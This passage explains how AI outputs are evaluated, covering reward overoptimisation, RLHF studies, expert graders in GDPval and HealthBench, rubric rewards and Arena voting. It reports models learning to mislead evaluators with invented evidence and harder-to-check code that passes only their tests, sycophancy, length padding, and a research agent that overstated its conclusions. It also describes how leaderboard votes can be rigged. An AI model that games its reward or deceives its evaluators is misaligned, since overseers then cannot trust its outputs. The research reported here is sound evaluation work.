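In these experiments, the KL penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model, much like stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

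Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If the developer covers the same distance in *k* equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of β*d* log *k*. In the invented example, one round to *d* = 7.4 loses all its gains, while two rounds would leave a score of about 2.6. The prediction assumes α and β stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

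Developers can also combine several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that they can't always fix the problem with a larger reward model, because each one starts from a language model that is expensive to train. Several reward models are less likely to all overrate a strange output than a single model is. But if they all learned from reviewers who liked charts, they will all overrate outputs with charts.

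The experiments of Gao and colleagues can't detect errors in the evaluators' own judgement. Their gold standard was itself a model trained on human judgements, so any bias it had learned counted as quality. If the gold model scored answers higher for including a chart, adding charts would count as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge this as the main limitation, and mention the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Their curve describes the gap between a reward model and its evaluators, but there is a further gap between the evaluators and ground truth. Actual quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold score.

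### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Allowing more divergence than about log *M* risks overoptimisation, and allowing less wastes some of the data.

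The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. It appears here because choosing a good output is like picking the highest of many random draws. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is only about 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from Arena. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log *M* by only 40%. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, and much better than formulas in which gains grow in proportion to *M* or √*M*. The evidence for √log *M* over log *M* is weaker, and for the smallest proxy the two fitted almost equally well.

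The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the gold model's choices. This suggests that inconsistent evaluators slow learning without changing its basic course. But the experiment did not test the effect of a bias that evaluators share, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

To test whether training on approval widens the gap between evaluators' judgements and the correct answers, researchers need tasks with known answers and real people to judge the model's outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two such tasks.

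In the question-answering task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from several people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all of them.

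The researchers trained the models with PPO on three rewards. For question answering, one reward model had been trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general votes on Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule to imitate evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It imitated them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one person and another.

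People then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 evaluators for question answering were native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 10 evaluators for programming were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

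Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
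|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Reduced effort does not explain this, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in errors was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward.

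The evaluators' comments help explain why. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

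As a control, the researchers trained models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfections in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

### A challenge to the result

The experiment had limits apart from the later questions about its code. The models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have today. Evaluators had three minutes with a 5,000-token passage that an ordinary reader would need about 15 minutes to read, so they could search it but not read it through. The programming model was trained on two automatic tests and not on anyone's approval, so its result is at least as much evidence about weak tests as about human feedback.

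A more serious objection is that major bugs in the training code may explain much of the findings. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reached this conclusion after reviewing the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They think the bugs made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

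This doesn't contradict the control with the true reward. A faulty set-up can still improve correctness when it rewards only correctness, and leave too much room for tricks when the reward is imperfect. The original measurements also remain informative about those particular models, because people did accept more of their wrong answers. But the critique undermines generalising from them to RLHF as developers normally practise it, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% shouldn't be used to estimate how much RLHF misleads people in general. The critics do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that models have misled people in practice.

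*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language both increased after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect rating of 5 rose to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On Marketplace, one of the study's benchmarks, four kinds of misleading language also became much more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The two increases may have a common cause, so researchers would have to compare responses that differ only in their misleading language to show that evaluators rewarded it.

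### Longer answers and favourite words

The best-documented change in style is that answers get longer. On Stack Exchange, the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.39. If a model starts out equally likely to write either of two answers that differ only in length, optimisation with β = 10 would make it write the longer one 98% of the time.

A model trained on evaluators' approval can learn to write longer answers without making them better. Singhal and colleagues found that reward rose during RLHF largely because outputs got longer, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model. Wen and colleagues cite a model trained on Stack Exchange votes whose answers grew longer while their quality fell. Gao and colleagues also report that optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have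 preferred short ones.

This can happen even if evaluators choose longer answers only for the information in them. The reward model still learns that longer answers are more likely to be chosen, and training can then raise the score by adding words, which is easier than adding information.

Individual words can spread in the same way. ChatGPT users noticed that it wrote "delve" and "intricate" far more often than most people do, and a popular explanation is that annotators preferred answers containing such words. Some people add that "delve" is more common in the formal English of Nigeria and other countries where companies hire annotators. Even a slight preference could have this effect. If a word appears in 1% of outputs and 55% of evaluators prefer the versions that contain it, optimisation with β = 10 would raise its share to about 7%.

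The cause is still in dispute, because the same words could spread even if evaluators didn't like them. The words may tend to appear in thorough, formal answers, which evaluators prefer for other reasons. Annotators may also have used them in the demonstrations that the model learned to imitate before any comparisons. Testing a model before and after preference training can show which stage made the words common. To find out whether evaluators like the words themselves, researchers would have to show them the same passage with and without those words.

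### What approval training improves

Optimising for evaluators' approval amplifies their good judgement as well as their biases. On some prompts, for example, stronger optimisation made replies less sycophantic. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped optimising before the fall would have had a better model.

Tests with people also support this. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations, and InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising. Evaluators can catch this kind of error relatively easily because they can check the answer against a text on the same page. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the trouble arose when evaluators had no time to check.

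Evidence from larger models suggests that the choice of comparisons matters more than whether preference training is used. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares pairs of models that started out the same but were then trained differently. Zephyr-7B, which its developers made from Mistral-7B with DPO, a form of preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. But when the researchers used DPO to discourage sycophancy, the rate fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model.

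The same study includes a model ten times as large. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base model and changed only the later stages of training. Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold from the earlier version to the later one. So a large model doesn't have to become more sycophantic as its developer refines it, although comparing the two finished models doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

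Making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to remove sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, and others that found sycophancy in leading systems. Sycophancy became much rarer between versions of the Llama models, but the internal components it shares with lying hardly changed. The new training may therefore have suppressed sycophancy without removing what produces it, in which case it could return on prompts unlike those used in training.

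## Do experts judge AI work better than crowd workers?

An evaluator may miss an error because she lacks the time to look for it or the knowledge to recognise it. Many mistakes of early language models took only attention to spot, such as a summary that contradicted the post it summarised, and ordinary annotators can judge these well. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) cites work from 2008 in which the pooled answers of non-experts matched expert quality on a range of language tasks.

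Pooling judgements fails when most reviewers miss the same thing, such as the hidden row in the start-up's spreadsheet. Suppose eleven reviewers spend ten minutes each on the spreadsheet, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the row. A majority will notice it only about 8% of the time. If one accountant would find it 80% of the time in the same total of 110 minutes, the start-up should hire the accountant.

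Developers have moved towards expert annotators as models have improved. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) describes a shift from large volumes of general annotation to specialists who can assess legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code. It is hard to show that expertise itself improves the judgements, because experts usually get more time as well. For example, Hosking and colleagues found far more factual errors than their crowd workers did, but checking the outputs rarely required a specialist, so the researchers may have just checked more carefully.

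### The companies that supply experts

Mercor began as a recruitment business in 2023 and now finds doctors, lawyers, writers and scientists to assess and correct model outputs. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop large general-purpose models, according to 茄子's summary of a financial document that The Information obtained.

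Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports the chief executive's claim of a larger figure, $2 billion in annualised revenue. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it reflects recent growth more than a year's actual sales. Contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay.

Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports 2026 annualised gross revenue of more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, up from $100 million eight months earlier for Micro1. Two older competitors are Surge AI, known for preference data from experts, and Scale AI, which was worth more than $29 billion in 2025 after Meta invested in it. Most of these figures come from company statements or unnamed sources, but they all indicate that the market is large and growing quickly.

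Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) cites Business Insider's report that Mercor's experts earned up to $100 an hour, and that the company paid more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day. That is roughly $50 per contractor per day, so most of them must work few hours or earn much less than the top rate. Business Insider also spoke to more than 60 data labellers around the world, who could make thousands of dollars a month but often found the work monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes morally draining.

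### When annotators use chatbots

Developers who pay people to judge AI outputs may get a chatbot's judgement instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise scientific abstracts. The researchers estimated from the workers' keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% had used a language model.

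A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), gave a similar task to 168 workers on Prolific, a site that many researchers use. A program trained to recognise machine-written summaries flagged 55% of submissions from workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% of the rest. Since 53% of workers had copied and pasted, about a third of the summaries were probably machine-written. Summarising abstracts is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

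Newer evidence suggests that crowd workers have continued to use language models to write their answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written responses. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often (60%), which suggests that others had overlooked some. Most of the 44 excluded such responses from their data, but 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

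These studies concern writing. Choosing between two outputs leaves no text to examine, so a developer would find it harder to detect a worker who had asked a chatbot which was better. If several workers ask the same chatbot, they will agree more often, but the developer will have gained only one opinion.

Experts may also use AI tools when they judge a model's answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, and 15.6% used ChatGPT. Those figures describe clinical work, not annotation, but a physician who consults such a tool about patients could easily consult it when annotating.

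### GDPval, where professionals grade professional work

OpenAI's GDPval took unusual care over both its tasks and its graders. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it chose the 44 mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, including nurses, lawyers, film editors and concierges. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through five human reviews on average.

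The experts had an average of 14 years' experience. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. For each of the 220 graded tasks, an expert received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. Software recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first comparison on a task. That time costs $86 at median US wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues think understates the cost of such experienced people.

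Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, the team scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

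agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

If one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement. On this measure, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, slightly less than the contractors who trained InstructGPT (72.6%). The experts' tasks were much harder and the treatment of ties may differ, so this doesn't show that professionals are less consistent. But the experts were far from unanimous, even with 14 years in their occupations and nearly two hours spent on each comparison.

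The raw agreement figure also depends on how one-sided the comparison is. GPT-4o, an older model, had a win rate of 12.5%. Leaving ties aside, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time (0.125² + 0.875²). Agreement was higher for weaker models, and Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell from a professional's. Graders see fewer of these easy cases as models approach the human standard.

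A win rate counts every loss equally, whether the work contained a dangerous medical error or was just slightly dull. In a follow-up, other experts rated how bad GPT-5's deliverables were when they had lost to the human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 26% of the ratings were "bad", and about 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong. In about 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original one and thought GPT-5's version was better.

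The team also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they don't show that the grader is nearly as accurate as an expert. The grader agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The team recommends human experts as the main method. It excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when a task required internet access.

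### What slides show that plain text doesn't

Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other format except plain text. GPT-5 led on plain text, although win rates remained low. The leader may have changed because the layout of a slide deck can also impress graders, whereas they can judge plain text only on its content and wording.

However, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations and involved different kinds of work. GPT-5's files also had faults that were not a matter of taste. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

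The team tried to fix these with a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to turn every page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and check that the work met the request. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points. This is some evidence that professionals reward presentation, but the prompt also asked for accuracy checks and less padding, so the gain may not have come entirely from the layout. To isolate the effect of layout, the team would have to give experts plain and polished versions of the same content.

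### Later scores and their graders

Scores have since risen a great deal, and in a 2026 update Patwardhan and colleagues report several models above 50% and the best at about 74% wins and ties. Because ties count towards the score, 50% is slightly short of parity. A model with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses would reach it. They describe expert comparisons as the method but don't specify who graded the newer models. If the automated grader did, its weaker agreement with experts on OpenAI's strongest models would matter more as those models improve.

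Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size means human or model graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra still ranked higher on the company's overall index. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each deliverable.

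The company's test of multi-week projects scores analysis and presentation separately. Astra improved on Sol in analysis but did worse in presentation. A developer who saw only an overall preference would miss this difference. The announcement doesn't identify the graders, so none of these results should be treated as expert judgement.

### HealthBench, where physicians write the standard

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, instead uses experts to write rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a grader marks it as met or not met.

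A language model, GPT-4.1, normally does the marking, so physicians only have to decide once what a good reply to a particular patient needs. The developer can then apply their decision to any number of replies from any model, and the result no longer depends on whether the next reviewer thinks of the right question.

Physicians still disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. OpenAI had them mark some replies to check its automatic grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well. In 22.5% of cases, at least one physician disagreed with the others. Most cases had two graders, and physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for that chance agreement gives a kappa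 of roughly 0.37, in the same range as for the crowd workers and contractors in earlier studies.

Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 82% came from how particular physicians responded to particular cases, and perhaps from inconsistency within one physician. The data can't separate these two because no physician judged the same case twice. Screening out a few bad graders would achieve very little, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

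Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation left out information or used ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when medicine had no settled answer. Developers might therefore reduce disagreement by writing better cases, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians also disagreed more often about borderline replies than about clearly good ones, but this finding is less informative because the researchers used the same votes to judge a reply's quality and to measure disagreement.

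Models now score above physicians on these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve replies from September 2024 models by editing them, while replies that physicians wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that, on a harder set from 2026, GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

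OpenAI developed both the test and the winning models, and a rubric can favour the kind of reply that models write. A physician may score lower than a model that covers every point because she answers in three sentences and leaves out what she considers obvious. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the newer set, HealthBench Professional, contains 525 cases with their own physician-written criteria and adjusts the score for the length of the reply. The adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but the comparison still measures how well a reply meets the criteria, not what happens to a patient.

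### Turning a rubric into a reward

A developer can also train a model on a rubric. In the method that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes, the reward can be the weighted share of criteria that an output meets:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ(*x*, *y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if output *y* meets criterion *j* for prompt *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. If the only criterion is "the answer is correct", this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward. With several criteria, it can cover work that has no single right answer.

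Suppose an accountant writes a rubric for the start-up's spreadsheet. She gives 5 points if the total on the front page equals the sum of its parts, 3 if every price has a source, 1 if the page states its assumptions and 1 for a clear chart. Both workbooks have sources and state their assumptions, so the charted one with the £32 million error scores 5 out of 10 and the plain one scores 9. With this rubric, the hurried reviewer who preferred the chart would have to add up the column before giving a score.

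The result depends on the weights as well as on the checking. If someone swaps them, with 1 point for the total and 5 for the chart, the wrong workbook scores 9 and the right one 5. An accountant knows which total is correct, but her training doesn't tell her exactly how much weight the total should get relative to a chart. Adding points together also lets minor strengths make up for a serious fault. *ClinConsensus* partly remedies this by giving no credit until a reply meets a minimum number of its 30 criteria.

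Rubrics can also make automatic checks stricter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes mathematical training in which a rubric penalises false steps that happen to lead to the right answer. It also reports that one mixture of rubrics and verifiable rewards did better than either alone. But written criteria can miss qualities that experts recognise. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study recovered the intended order of quality far better by comparing documents than by scoring them with rubrics, even if the length of the documents helped them.

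### Experts with days to inspect the work

The graders in GDPval had about two hours to judge which deliverable was better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave experts a far more demanding job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, one about controlling the personas of language models and the other about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

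For each question, an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself) had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and couldn't see the original papers. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and which results would be new.

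Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers praised their literature searches. The faults were in the reasoning. In one paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". In the other, the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it tested. A crowd worker could have noticed that both papers exceeded the page limit, but would have struggled to tell that the main conclusions didn't follow.

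AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the experts. The agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and its final reports mentioned most of the experts' main criticisms. But the reports listed these among many minor ones, and the agent responded by adding caveats without changing its approach. The experts did better partly because they knew which faults were fatal. Since both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good one. At least one outside tool wrongly recommended accepting early drafts.

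The experts may also have been biased. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study that reported their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers' quality was too low for this to matter, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Two low scores from confident reviewers are good evidence about these two papers, but little evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions.

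Expert review is less dependable when the work is closer to the standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Those reviewers were also researchers, but they had less time and often knew less about the exact question than the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

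### What expert time costs, and what it can't settle

The time experts need limits how much a developer can rely on them. Lee's formula requires 731 judgements for a 56% preference. At 109 minutes each, these would take about 1,330 hours and cost $133,000 at $100 an hour. A developer can afford this for an important release but not for every small change in training. For those changes, it has to use a cheaper method and have experts check it or write its rubrics.

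The same cost falls on anybody who uses a model for professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate how long a task takes if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

In GDPval, reviewing a model's output took an average of 109 minutes, while a professional working alone needed 404. If the model's own working time is negligible, trying the model first saves time only when its win rate is above 109/404, or about 27%. GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down. With GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39.0%, she would have worked about 1.12 times as fast. She could save more time by reviewing less carefully, but the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which careful review is meant to catch.

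More time would not settle every disagreement either. An accountant with enough time can work out the right total in the spreadsheet, but she has no special authority over whether the customer should get a chart.

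## How do public votes rank models, and what distorts the ranking?

People can judge for themselves which AI outputs they prefer, and public voting sites collect these judgements on a large scale. The best known is Arena, which began in April 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

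*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a battle, Arena's term for a contest between two models. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The site chooses the models and hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either model, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad.

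The site's founders chose comparisons because it would be hard to make thousands of strangers apply the same rubric, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*. They also let visitors ask anything, and when they sorted the prompts by subject, the largest of the 600 topics made up only about 1% of the total.

### From votes to scores

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry score for every model to all the votes at once. If it ranked models by the share of battles they won, a model that had mostly faced weak opponents would rank too high. Arena reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where about 174 points equal a gap of 1 on the scale used for reward models.

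| Gap in points | Battles the higher-scoring model wins, leaving ties aside |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

Two models don't have to meet for Arena to compare them, because the formula can add up their gaps to opponents they share.

Arena draws some pairs of models more often than others. Its 2024 design favoured pairs whose results were most uncertain. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. It saved much less on the overall scores, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200. When Arena calculates the scores, it gives less weight to each vote on a frequently drawn pair, so that these votes don't dominate.

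Each score has a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in who visited, what they asked and how they voted. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes from the same public, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce. The interval doesn't account for biases that more votes wouldn't remove, such as voters' shared preference for long answers.

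Chiang and colleagues also used the intervals to rank the models. A model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. This rule rarely places a model below its true rank, but it can easily place one above it.

### The comparison with experts

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students served as the experts and judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

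| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Agreement, voters with each expert | Agreement between experts | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, each expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

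One-sided battles inflate these agreement figures, as they did in GDPval. Given how often each preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama, voters and the first expert would have agreed about 75% of the time even if their choices in individual battles had been unrelated, slightly more than the 72.8% observed. This calculation leaves out ties, which could change it, and agreement in the other three comparisons was above chance. But the study is much better evidence that voters can tell which model is stronger overall than that they can tell which answer is better in a given battle.

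A ranking needs only the overall result, and here the voters got the order right but understated the lead. The 81.2% win rate from their votes corresponds to a gap of about 254 points, while the first expert's 89.4% corresponds to about 370. Random mistakes shrink the gap because they pull every win rate towards 50%. The test used models more than 200 points apart, so it can't show whether votes rank closely matched models correctly.

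### Who votes, and how someone could cheat

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English. The mix of prompts also affects the result. In a small test with a language model as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of those about film recommendations. On a site whose visitors asked mostly about films, the two models would score almost the same.

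Scale AI launched a rival called SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its votes come from Scale's own contributors, and the company knows enough about their backgrounds to rank models separately by voters' country, language, profession and other features. This shows whose preferences a ranking reflects, but Scale may have a conflict of interest because it counts developers among its customers and Meta is a major investor. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) replaces the voters with language models that judge one another. Across 66 models, its results correlated up to 97% with human judgements, at much lower cost.

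Anonymous voting can also be manipulated. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites several studies of the problem, including one in which Huang and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. An attacker could then vote for the same model whenever it appeared, and the researchers estimated that roughly a thousand votes would be enough to change the ranking. Min and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred could be enough if the attacker also voted in battles between other models, because the ratings are calculated together and every vote affects them. Both studies used simulations, so they show that Arena was vulnerable but not that anyone had rigged it.

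Arena's founders tested a method that detects unusual voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test included 25 ordinary users and 25 who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves, for example by entering "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, the method flagged 14 people, 13 of them from the abnormal group. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, and people trying to avoid detection would be harder to catch.

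### Correcting for style

Honest voters can still favour long or heavily formatted answers. Arena corrects for this by adding the style of the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Here *s* is a model's score before conversion to points. The four *z* terms measure how much longer A's answer is than B's and how many more headings, lists and bold phrases it contains. Each γ is the effect of one of these features on the vote. Arena estimates the γs and the scores together, and can separate them because a model's answers vary in style. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the fit attributes those extra wins to length and not to the model.

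Suppose a verbose model beats a concise one 58% of the time, a gap of 56 points. If its extra length typically adds 0.2 to the sum inside σ, the corrected gap is 21 points. The formula predicts that the verbose model would win 53% of battles in which both answers had the same style.

The correction changed the ranking when Arena introduced it in August 2024. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that had ranked alongside much larger ones, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. But it can only correct for features that are measured, and voters also respond to warmth, jokes and emojis.

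### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version of one model, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled this version experimental, but many people assumed it was the one they could download. When they tried the public version, they noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

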